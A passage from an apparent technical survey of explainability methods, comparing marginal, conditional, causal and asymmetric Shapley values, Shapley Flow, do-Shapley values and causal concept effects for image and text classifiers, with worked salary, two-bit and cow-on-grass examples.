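The rules usually give different results when inputs are dependent. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the widely used SHAP method in 2017, defined v by the conditional rule. Because that rule is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal rule, and others then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues objected that v should be defined by the marginal rule instead.

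Their argument relies on the distinction between an object's true features and the numbers that someone plugs into the model. Draw an arrow from each true feature to the corresponding input, and from each input to Ŷ. The true features may affect one another in any way, but there are no arrows between the inputs. Setting the inputs in S cuts the arrows that lead into them from the true features and leaves everything else as it was. The other inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution, including any dependence among themselves:

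E[Ŷ | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

This is the marginal rule. If S contains a single input, it gives the interventional expectation used to compute the ACE. The conditional rule replaces intervention with observation, like judging the effect of Cheryl's bananas by the days she happens to eat them. Observing one input changes what the others are likely to be, so part of the change in v may come from those other inputs.

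Janzing and colleagues give an example with two bits that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. For the input (1, 1), the two rules give:

| Known inputs | v, conditional rule | v, marginal rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional rule, x₂ adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Its credit is the average over the two orders, (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4, and x₁ also gets 1/4. Under the marginal rule, x₂ adds nothing in either order, so it gets 0 and x₁ gets the full 1/2.

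This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the game's value function v, not to the model f. Under the conditional rule, learning x₂ raises v from 1/2 to 1, so x₂ is not a dummy even though the model never uses it. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) confirms that marginal Shapley values always give zero to an input that the function doesn't depend on.

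The conditional rule also gives credit to unused inputs on real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements. Seven of them had coefficients of zero, but the conditional rule gave credit to all seven. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calculates this credit for a linear model of two standardised inputs with correlation ρ. If the model uses only x₂, with coefficient β, the unused x₁ gets a credit of ½ρβx₁. At a correlation of 0.8, an unused input one standard deviation above its mean gets 0.4β.

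Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, where they took the right answer to be the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean. The marginal rule gives exactly this value for any linear model. It came much closer to the right answer than the conditional rule did, but the experiments mostly show how far the conditional rule departs from that value.

The conditional rule is also hard to estimate. If nobody else in the data shares any of a person's exact values, revealing any one input leaves only that person's record. The first input revealed then gets all the credit, so averaging over all orders gives every input an equal share. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that adding even a tiny amount of noise to the data can cause this. Smoothing helps, but the credits then depend on the amount of smoothing. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation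 Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown, so one has to approximate it for many different sets of known inputs.

### Inputs that never occur

The marginal rule has a problem of its own. To explain the output at (1, 1), one has to run the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Training puts no constraint on what the model does there. The following four functions agree on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no amount of data could distinguish them:

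| Function | Marginal credits of x₁ and x₂ | Conditional credits of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x₂ | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| x₁ · x₂ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| 11x₁ − 10x₂ | 5.5, −5 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make a general version of this argument for the conditional rule in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Realistic inputs often lie on or near a data manifold, a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. Combining known values from one case with values from another usually produces an input off this surface, such as an image made of pixels from two different digits. Neural networks can give erratic outputs on such inputs. The conditional rule uses only outputs on realistic inputs, so Frye and colleagues call its results on-manifold Shapley values.

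In one experiment by Frye and colleagues, the marginal rule often gave wrong explanations of a perfectly accurate model, a tree-based outlier detector. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In the 1% that were outliers, the first five features broke a pattern that held in all the other cases. They counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features received the five largest credits. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when the data had very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. The marginal rule failed because it mixed features from different cases, which broke the pattern and created new outliers that the detector then reported. The conditional rule did far better.

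A second experiment by Frye and colleagues is harder to judge. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to reduce its dependence on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. The marginal credit for sex fell to zero, while the conditional credits of the two networks stayed similar. The zero is the right answer for someone who wants to know what happens when a clerk changes the entry for sex and nothing else. Frye and colleagues see it as hiding a bias, but it misleads only people who take it to show that the predictions don't differ by sex. They could still differ, because the network may infer sex from other inputs.

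This freedom also allows deliberate deception. Someone can build a model that discriminates on every realistic input but not on the unrealistic combinations that the marginal rule relies on. The sensitive input may then get little or no credit, although it determines decisions about real people.

Two of the three people who had argued for the marginal rule later accepted part of this objection. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, keep the intervention but discard the combinations that fall outside a chosen region Z of realistic inputs:

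v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z]

They tested the rules on simulated data in which two inputs had a correlation of 0.85 and the model used only the first. The marginal rule always correctly ranked the first input higher. Their method got the order wrong in 4% of cases, and the conditional rule did so in more than 30%. They then altered the model outside a region that contained about 99.9% of the data. After this change, the marginal rule was wrong in more than half the cases and their method in about 10%. A smaller Z gives more protection against such changes but moves the result further from the effect of a pure intervention.

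Taufiq and colleagues also tried classifiers that relied only on race for realistic inputs and on irrelevant columns otherwise. The marginal rule ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. So did the conditional rule, because they had made those columns correlate with race. Their own method ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an irrelevant column first. However, the test favoured their method, because its Z had the same boundary they had used to build the deceptive classifiers. An auditor wouldn't know that boundary.

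Restricting the region can't help when one input fully determines another. In the two-bit example, Z contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), so once either bit is set to 1, only (1, 1) is left. The unused x₂ therefore gets 1/4, as it does under the conditional rule.

### Explaining the model or the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither rule is better in general. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so the explanation should be true to the model. A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a drug cares little about any particular model and wants an explanation that is true to the data.

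For the loan case, they trained a model on data from a lending site and set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to their average values, one after another. Predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the marginal rule. This is to be expected, because the test changes some inputs while leaving the others alone. The result doesn't show that applicants could make those changes separately in real life.

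The biological case used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The first model was a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. With this model, ranking genes by the conditional rule recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by the marginal rule, because the conditional rule spread credit to the ignored genes. But the marginal rule did about as well with a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that second model took seconds, whereas the preparation for the conditional rule took six hours.

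Frye and colleagues show that if the model's predicted probabilities are exactly right, the conditional v(S) becomes p(y | x_S), the probability of the outcome given the known inputs. The credits then measure how well each input predicts Y, so credits that are "true to the data" can go to inputs that don't cause Y. Trouser size would get plenty of credit for BMI, and so would a gene that merely varies with a causal gene.

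Rozenfeld makes a related objection to the conditional rule. In the two-bit example, a version of the Shapley value that always reveals causes before their effects would give the full 1/2 to x₁ if x₁ causes x₂, and to x₂ if x₂ causes x₁. The conditional rule averages these answers and gives each bit 1/4, as if each causal direction held half the time. Rozenfeld therefore prefers the marginal rule and regards its unrealistic inputs as a mostly practical problem. That seems too optimistic, because collecting more data won't supply combinations that can't exist, such as Rozenfeld's own example of a driving licence held by someone under 16.

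Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, address the dispute by distinguishing three meanings of an irrelevant input. Changing the input may leave the function's output unchanged, the input may be statistically independent of the outcome, or it may add no information once the other inputs are known. They prove that the first and third meanings coincide under certain conditions, including that no input is redundant. The two-bit example breaks this condition, and there changing x₁ changes the output even though x₁ adds no information once x₂ is known. The distinctions also explain the disagreement about the census network. A network can ignore the entry for sex and still violate demographic parity, a fairness criterion that requires predictions to be statistically independent of sex.

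Researchers still disagree on which rule is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* treats the conditional rule as standard, while *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the marginal rule the most common. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for the conditional rule, attributes the continued use of the marginal rule to simpler computation and convenient software. *InstaSHAP* (2025) favours the conditional rule, arguing that the marginal one overemphasises the model's algebraic form.

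The choice may matter less to the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of filling in missing inputs, using 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. None of the eight reliably improved the accuracy of decisions. The conditional rule raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58% compared with no explanation, which is worrying when accuracy doesn't improve. Participants found explanations clearest when the missing inputs were drawn independently of one another, which produces even less realistic combinations than the marginal rule. The models were logistic regressions and tree ensembles, but neural networks might well give similar results, because participants saw only a model's score and the explanation, next to a summary of the case data. Participants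 were also judging the real outcome Y, and an accurate account of Ŷ needn't help with that.

For someone choosing between the rules, the question to be answered matters more than the axioms:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| How does Ŷ respond if someone enters different values for some inputs and leaves the rest alone? | Marginal |
| How much does learning an input's value change the Ŷ one would expect? | Conditional |
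| How would Ŷ change if a person actually ran more? | Neither, without a causal model of the inputs |

The marginal rule can't answer the last question because, as Flaxman and colleagues point out, its causal interpretation assumes that no input affects another. Even if running makes people eat more, the marginal rule combines the new mileage with the calorie intake of people in general, however far they run. The conditional rule uses the calorie intake of people who run that far. This gives the right answer if they eat more only because they run, but not if something else leads the same people to run far and eat more.

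## What counts as an input's effect when inputs cause one another?

If running more makes a person eat more, there are two ways to measure how running affects a network's BMI prediction. One is to change only the input for miles run. The other is to also change the input for calories eaten by the amount the extra running would change it.

A linear network makes the difference easy to compute. Suppose it predicts salary, in thousands of dollars above the average, from years of education (T) and grade of seniority (Z), both measured as differences from the average:

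Ŷ = f(T, Z) = 2T + 3Z

Outside the network, education helps people get promoted. Each extra year of education (T) raises seniority (Z) by half a grade on average, so Z = 0.5T + noise. The person in question has one year more education and half a grade more seniority than average. The network outputs 3.5 for this person and 0 for someone average on both, and the problem is how much of the 3.5 to attribute to education.

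### Direct, indirect and total effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines several kinds of effect, which Kancheti and colleagues apply to a network's output. In the formulas below, t₀ is a reference value of T, t is the new value, and Z(t) is the value Z would take under do(T = t). The formulas leave out inputs that T doesn't affect, since one averages over them.

| Effect on Ŷ of changing T from t₀ to t | Formula | Salary example |
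|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect at Z = z | f(t, z) − f(t₀, z) | 2 |
| Natural direct effect | E[f(t, Z(t₀))] − E[f(t₀, Z(t₀))] | 2 |
| Natural indirect effect | E[f(t₀, Z(t))] − E[f(t₀, Z(t₀))] | 1.5 |
| Total effect | E[f(t, Z(t))] − E[f(t₀, Z(t₀))] | 3.5 |

The controlled direct effect comes from changing education while holding everyone's seniority at one chosen grade. The natural direct effect comes from changing education while leaving each person's seniority where it would have been without the extra education. The natural indirect effect comes from keeping the entry for education the same and changing seniority to what it would have been if the person had studied for another year.

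The controlled and natural direct effects are equal here only because the network is linear. Suppose it had an extra term 4TZ, so that education paid more at higher grades. The controlled direct effect would then be 2 + 4z, which varies with grade. The total effect would be 5.5, but the natural direct and indirect effects would still be 2 and 1.5, because the remaining 2 appears only when both inputs change together. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* describes the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which is true only without such an interaction. The total effect always equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from t back to t₀. Here that is 2 − (−3.5) = 5.5.

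Kancheti and colleagues give the example of a drug that lowers BMI but also affects how much people exercise. If everyone in a trial gets a free gym membership and therefore exercises enough, the trial measures a controlled direct effect. The paper says that a trial giving memberships only to people who already exercise measures the natural direct effect, at people's usual level of exercise. A trial with no memberships measures the total effect. The second design seems doubtful, because the drug could still lead people without a membership to start exercising.

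### What one has to know

The controlled direct effect can be computed from the network alone. It is the network's output at (t, z) minus its output at (t₀, z), where z denotes the values of the other inputs. Because this difference can depend on z, Kancheti and colleagues average it over the values of z in the data. The average equals the partial dependence curve minus its value at t₀.

The other effects depend on Z(t), which is a fact about the world. Working it out requires a causal graph that shows which inputs are mediators, equations for how those mediators respond to T, and the assumption that T and the mediators have no hidden confounder. Kancheti and colleagues point out that one can't tell from the training data which inputs are mediators, because different graphs can fit the same data and imply different effects. A hidden confounder would make the equations wrong. If ambitious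 people both study longer and get promoted sooner, and nobody records ambition, the slope of 0.5 overstates education's effect on seniority, and the total effect of 3.5 is too high.

In one respect, natural effects are easier to study in a network than in the world. If we know what seniority a person would have had without an extra year of education, we can run the network on that seniority together with the extra year. Nobody can observe what the person would earn with that combination.

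Isolating the effect that runs through one mediator is harder. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) gives the condition that T must not cause any confounder of the mediator and the outcome. Inputs to a network can easily violate this condition. Suppose education also affects which city people work in, the city affects their seniority, and the network uses all three inputs. The city is then an effect of education and a common cause of seniority and Ŷ, so the graph and the data alone can't determine how much of education's effect runs through seniority. Kancheti and colleagues avoid the problem by treating all the inputs that T affects as one group of mediators.

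### Causal Shapley values

These effects describe one input at a time. To divide the whole 3.5 between education and seniority, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep Shapley's formula but define the value of a set of known inputs by an intervention on the real features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Here, an intervention also changes the inputs downstream of it in the causal graph, whereas the marginal rule leaves the distribution of the remaining inputs unchanged. Giving someone an extra year of education raises their expected seniority to 0.5, so v(T) = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Promoting someone by half a grade doesn't change their education, so v(Z) = 1.5. With both known, v is 3.5.

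| Order | Credit to education | Credit to seniority |
|---|---|---|
| Education first | 3.5 | 0 |
| Seniority first | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average | 2.75 | 0.75 |

The marginal rule gives 2 and 1.5 in either order.

Heskes and colleagues also split each credit into a direct and an indirect part, which for education's 2.75 are 2 and 0.75. The indirect part is only half of 1.5 because in half the orders seniority already has its final value when education comes in, so education can no longer affect it. Education's credit therefore equals neither its direct effect (2) nor its total effect (3.5). *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* similarly objects that causal Shapley values take indirect effects into account but don't equal the causal effects that back-door adjustment gives.

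### Putting causes first

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had proposed another way to use causal knowledge, which drops the symmetry axiom. They argue that if one input completely determines another, one might want to give all the credit to the cause. Without symmetry, one can weight the orders in any way and still satisfy the other axioms. Their "distal" version uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the salary example this leaves a single order, so education gets 3.5 and seniority gets 0.

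Seniority gets zero because this person has exactly the seniority one would expect from their education, not because seniority is unimportant to the network. For someone with the same education whose seniority was 1.5 grades above average, the output would be 6.5, and seniority would get 3 of it for the one grade that education doesn't explain.

Frye and colleagues don't require a complete causal graph. For a network that predicts high or low income from census data, they assumed only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight inputs. On average over the data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and hours worked. They attribute about 3% of the network's accuracy to sex. That is quite a lot, since the network is right 85% of the time and always guessing the more common answer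 would be right 76% of the time. However, they use the conditional rule, so sex gets credit for whatever it predicts about the later inputs, even where it doesn't affect them causally.

Heskes and colleagues show why this matters by comparing four causal structures that produce the same data. The table applies their comparison to the salary network, assuming that education and seniority are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. Each cell gives education's credit first, then seniority's.

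| Relation in the world | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Education raises seniority | 2.75, 0.75 | 3.5, 0 |
| Seniority raises education (employers pay senior staff to study) | 1.75, 1.75 | 1.5, 2 |
| A hidden confounder raises both | 2, 1.5 | 2.5, 1 |
| Each raises the other | 2.5, 1 | 2.5, 1 |

In every row, the marginal rule gives 2 and 1.5, and the ordinary conditional rule gives 2.5 and 1. The third row shows the main weakness of the asymmetric values. With a hidden confounder, neither input comes first, so the method falls back on the conditional rule and credits education for an influence on seniority that it doesn't have.

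Asymmetric Shapley values are also unstable. When the exclusive-or of two fair bits is 1, each bit has a Shapley value of 1/4. Heskes and colleagues point out that declaring that the first bit causally precedes the second, even if its influence has zero strength, changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2, while causal Shapley values stay at 1/4.

Heskes and colleagues ask users of causal Shapley values for only a partial order of the inputs, not the full causal graph. Inputs whose order is unknown form a group, and the user says whether each group's members vary together because of a hidden confounder or because they affect one another. Setting one member leaves the others unchanged in the first case and changes them in the second. The R and Python software *shapr* uses this information to compute both causal and asymmetric Shapley values. But in the table's example, a user who got the direction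 of the arrow wrong would give education 1.75 instead of 2.75, and could not detect the mistake from the data.

### Credit for arrows instead of inputs

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object that causal Shapley values make an input share credit with its own effects. Suppose the salary network also receives a person's professional qualifications but does not use them, and education affects seniority only through those qualifications. In each ordering, credit for the indirect effect of 1.5 now goes to whichever of the three inputs comes first, so education's average credit falls from 2.75 to 2.5, although its effect on the output has not changed.

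Their alternative, Shapley Flow, gives credit to the arrows of the causal graph:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| Education → output | 2 |
| Education → seniority | 1.5 |
| Seniority → output | 1.5 |

The method starts with every variable at its reference value and sends the new values along the arrows, one path at a time. Until the method follows an arrow, the variable at its end is computed from the old value of the variable at its start. Whenever the output changes, every arrow on the path just followed gets credit for the change, and the method averages these credits over many orders of the paths. The credits of all three arrows add up to 5 because the 1.5 passes through two of them, but the arrows crossed by any cut that separates education from the output add up to 3.5. Wang and colleagues prove that this is the only method of crediting arrows that satisfies versions of Shapley's axioms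 at every such cut and gives an arrow the same credit at each cut it crosses.

The arrows show both the direct effect of education (2) and its total effect (2 + 1.5), which a single credit per input cannot do. In tests on linear models, Shapley Flow recovered both effects without error, while each of the three other methods got at least one wrong. Because the graph the method used also defined the right answers, these tests check that the method does what it should but don't show that it works when the graph is uncertain.

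Wang and colleagues also used a model made of decision trees that predicts survival from health survey data. When they compared one 40-year-old with a 35-year-old, the conditional rule made age look protective. The 40-year-old's magnesium level was typical of someone older, so revealing their age after the magnesium level lowered the predicted risk. With Shapley Flow, age raised the predicted risk, partly through blood pressure. But Shapley Flow needs a complete causal graph, and Wang and colleagues call their graph for this example an oversimplification.

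### From the output to the real outcome

All of these methods explain the prediction Ŷ. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) explains the real outcome Y instead. It uses the same formula as Heskes and colleagues with Y in place of Ŷ, v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], and calls the results do-Shapley values. In its example, a video streaming company wants to know how much sales calls, discounts, bugs and other factors contribute to keeping its customers. The company has to infer the effects of interventions from its records and a causal graph.

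Jung and colleagues state their axioms in terms of interventions. The credits of all the variables must add up to the effect of setting them all, and the credits of any subset must approximate the effect of setting that subset. A variable gets zero credit if setting it never has an effect, and variables with the same effects get the same credit. They prove that only do-Shapley values meet these requirements. The axioms therefore determine v, but only if one has already decided to ask about interventions on the real variables.

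With d variables there are 2ᵈ sets, and the graph and data must determine the effect of intervening on each set. Jung and colleagues show that this holds if no chain of hidden confounders links a variable to one of its direct effects. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that checking the d interventions on single variables is both necessary and sufficient. For 20 variables, this means 20 checks instead of about a million.

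Jung and colleagues also propose three estimators. One combines a model of the outcome with a model of how the variables come to take their values, and it still converges to the right answer if one of the two models is wrong. In simulations on three causal graphs, this estimator's rankings of the variables had correlations of 0.8 to 1 with the true rankings. The correlations for the conditional rule were −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52. All the simulations gave the estimators the correct causal graph, which a company would rarely have.

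A remaining practical problem is that each set of variables may need its own formula and fitted models. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, instead train a single SCM to reproduce the data and simulate every intervention in it. The simulation gives the correct answer if the graph is right, the data determine the effect, and the SCM fits the data perfectly, even if the SCM's equations differ from the real ones. The fit matters in practice, and on synthetic data flexible SCMs gave more accurate values than a linear one. Unlike the estimator of Jung and colleagues, this approach has no guarantee against an error in one of its models.

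Parafita and colleagues also save time by skipping redundant interventions. In a chain A → B → Y, setting A doesn't affect Y once B is fixed. Witter and colleagues use this to compute the values exactly, in time proportional to the number of input sets with distinct effects. On 156 real datasets, this number was often far below 2ᵈ, the total number of sets for d inputs. However, they learned the causal graphs from the data, so the results show the method's speed but not whether its answers are correct in the real world.

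The saving disappears for an ordinary network that uses all its inputs, because each input has its own arrow to Ŷ. Setting one input therefore never makes another redundant, and all 2ᵈ sets remain. Parafita and colleagues suggest leaving out inputs that affect the outcome only through others. That may be good advice for building a model, but it doesn't help explain a finished one.

### Do indirect effects exist in a network?

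Janzing and colleagues distinguish a network's inputs from the real features. In their view, every effect in the network is direct, and the marginal rule correctly gives education 2 and seniority 1.5.

Heskes and colleagues give up that separation because they want explanations that match how people reason about causes. They object that the marginal rule ignores root causes with strong indirect effects, such as genetic markers. Their main example is another decision-tree model, which predicts bicycle rentals in Washington from the season and the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal rule produced nearly the same explanation for both days, based mostly on temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December, and causal Shapley values reflect this by giving part of the credit to the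 season. Heskes and colleagues support this approach with a psychological theory that people explain events by comparing them with what is normal. They say that further user studies are needed to test whether users find such explanations more helpful.

*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* uses fairness to argue that explanations should include indirect effects. In its example, a network predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status should have no direct effect on the prediction, but it may have an indirect effect through education and job role, which it influences in the real world. An explanation that shows only direct effects would omit this indirect effect. The paper agrees with Janzing and colleagues that an ordinary network has no indirect effects, so it adds connections between the inputs.

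The disagreement is mostly about which intervention to explain. The answer 2 would be wrong for someone who asks how the prediction would change if they studied for another year. Rozenfeld prefers the marginal rule to the conditional one but also welcomes attempts to add causal information. Janzing and Blöbaum, two of the three people who argued for the marginal rule, also helped invent do-Shapley values.

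A third question is how much a variable adds itself, apart from what it inherits from its causes. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by rewriting every variable in terms of the noise that enters upstream. For the salary network this gives Ŷ = 3.5T + 3 × (noise in Z), so seniority contributes only the part that education doesn't explain.

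For most purposes, it seems better to report the direct effect of 2 and the total effect of 3.5 separately than to merge them into a credit of 2.75, which measures neither. The direct effect is also safer, because errors in the causal graph can't affect it. Even a correct total effect combines how education changes seniority in the world with how the network uses both inputs. If the network gives education too much weight because people from well-connected families are more likely both to graduate and to earn a lot, another year of study will still raise the predicted salary by 3.5 on average, but it will raise the actual salary by less.

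## How are effects measured for concepts and internal units?

The inputs in the examples so far were named variables, such as calories or years of education. But an image classifier takes in pixels, and a language model takes in words or parts of words. Setting one pixel to black and measuring how the output changes is easy but rarely useful, because people want to know whether a classifier relies on things like a patient's sex or the grass behind a cow. These are concepts, properties that people recognise in an input but that no single pixel or word represents.

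We can't set a concept directly, because the input has no entry for it. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, point out that if we delete a politician's name from an article, a classifier could probably still tell from the remaining text who the article is about. To change a concept, we need a new input that is the same in every other respect. We could run the network on that input, but we don't have it. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) notes that this is the usual obstacle to causal inference, and that it remains even when the network is deterministic and we can see everything inside it.

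### Defining the effect of a concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, treat concepts as causes of the image:

- concepts = a function of noise
- image = g(concepts, noise)
- Ŷ = f(image)

The causal concept effect (CaCE) of a concept C that is either present or absent is then

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

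The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the usual average causal effect of a binary variable, with a concept in place of an input. It depends on both the network f, which we know exactly, and g, the process that turns concepts into images, which we rarely know. For example, the effect of "a car" can depend on whether we paste the same car into every photo or photograph streets that have cars in them. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which fails for concepts that exclude one another, such as day and night.

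Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define an individual version, the ICaCE, for a single input x that arose from a situation u:

ICaCE = E[f(new x) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

If x is a restaurant review, u is everything about the visit and the diner apart from the concept. The formula takes an expectation because the same diner, after the same meal with better service, could have written many different reviews. In practice, Abraham and colleagues use one rewritten review. Averaging the ICaCE over many reviews estimates the CaCE.

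### Observed and interventional differences

Suppose two classifiers score photos for how likely they are to show a cow. Both learned from farm photos in which cows mostly stand on grass. Classifier A uses the grass as a clue and classifier B ignores it. They give these scores to 100 test photos:

| Photo | Number | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
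| Cow, no grass | 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Grass, no cow | 5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 45 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Adding grass to a photo and changing nothing else raises A's score by 0.3 and leaves B's the same, so the CaCE of grass is 0.3 for A and 0 for B. The observed differences in average score are larger and make both classifiers seem to depend heavily on grass. A's average score is 0.85 for photos with grass and 0.15 for photos without it, a difference of 0.70. B's averages are 0.82 and 0.18, a difference of 0.64.

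Back-door adjustment would give the right answer here, because we know which photos contain a cow and can compare photos that match in that respect. Goyal and colleagues think adjustment can't work for most real photos, which have too many confounding concepts that nobody has recorded.

A concept can also change the average score without changing any decision. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding a concept would produce a given prediction, among cases that have neither the concept nor the prediction. For example, A might report a cow whenever its score exceeds 0.5. Adding grass to a photo with neither grass nor a cow raises the score only to 0.4, so grass has a probability of sufficiency of 0, although its CaCE is 0.3. The probability of sufficiency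 for cows is 1.

Their framework combines the network with a mapping from concepts to inputs and a causal model of the concepts, so intervening on one concept can also change others. If grass attracted cows in the causal model, adding grass would sometimes add a cow, and the probability for grass would be above 0. The result then depends on the causal model as well as the network, as with the total effects of education on a salary prediction.

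### Generating a new image

Goyal and colleagues approximate the intervention with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images from a class label, a concept label and random numbers. One method generates two images from the same random numbers, one with the concept and one without. Another infers the random numbers that fit a real image, regenerates the image with the concept flipped, and compares the classifier's outputs on the two images.

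They tested both methods on two datasets where they could also carry out the intervention exactly. In one, the classifier's task was to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was colour. In the other, the task was to distinguish bathrooms from showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the photo. The percentages show how often the concept occurred in each class.

| Data | Observed difference | True CaCE | Two drawn images | Real and redrawn image |
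|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% and 40% | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Bars, 99% and 1% | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Rooms, 60% and 40% | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Rooms, 99% and 1% | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

Comparing two generated images worked well, but comparing a real image with a regenerated one roughly halved the larger measured effects. One reason may be that the second comparison includes all of the generator's errors, while two generated images share many of them.

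The generator can also change the wrong concept. It learns from the same kind of biased data as the classifier, so if bicycles usually appear near cars, it may add a car when asked for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. The class label itself should have a large effect, and a meaningless label assigned at random should have almost none (0.003 on images of coloured digits). Failing either check suggests a problem with the estimate, but passing both doesn't show that the estimate is right.

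For photos of celebrities, the true effect was unknown, so a second image generator served as the reference. In the most biased data, the redrawing method put the effect of blond hair on a gender classifier at 0.51, and the reference put it at 0.52. But the reference also compared real images with generated ones, so it may have the same flaw that halved the effects in the table.

### Rewriting a text

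In 2020, Feder and colleagues considered it too hard in most cases for a program to rewrite a text so that only one concept changed. Abraham and colleagues paid people to do it. Starting from 2,299 restaurant reviews, workers changed what the review said about the food, service, ambience or noise and tried to leave the rest alone, for a total of 15,089 texts. Five people then gave each text a star rating. This makes it possible to compare the effect of a concept on readers' ratings (Y) with its effect on the ratings predicted by BERT, a language model from 2018 that they had trained for the task (Ŷ):

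| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Effect on readers' ratings | Effect on BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambience | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT ranked the effects in the right order but overstated the effect of service by 45%. Abraham and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it captured the real effects. Human rewriting is also imperfect, because workers often had to change a large part of the text and may have changed its style or length along with the concept.

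Language models can now write counterfactual texts much more cheaply than people can. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to change one concept in a text and hold its confounders fixed. Writing these instructions requires a causal graph to distinguish confounders from mediators, because holding a mediator fixed removes part of the total effect. For example, if loud music spoils a restaurant's ambience, the model adding loud music to a review must be free to make the ambience worse, unless the aim is to measure only the direct effect of noise.

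The rewriter may also change things it was not asked to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues studied this problem in *RATE* (2024), using reward models, which score a language model's answers to help train it. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the 2-point rise cannot be attributed to the first letter alone.

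Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of 0, because neither has typos. Across the whole dataset, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the estimates from single rewrites and from observed differences moved further from zero as the typos increased. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

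The correction assumes that the rewriter's accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the concept's effect. The first assumption fails if the rewriter lengthens answers when it makes them more polite and shortens them when it makes them ruder. The difference in length would then remain after two rewrites.

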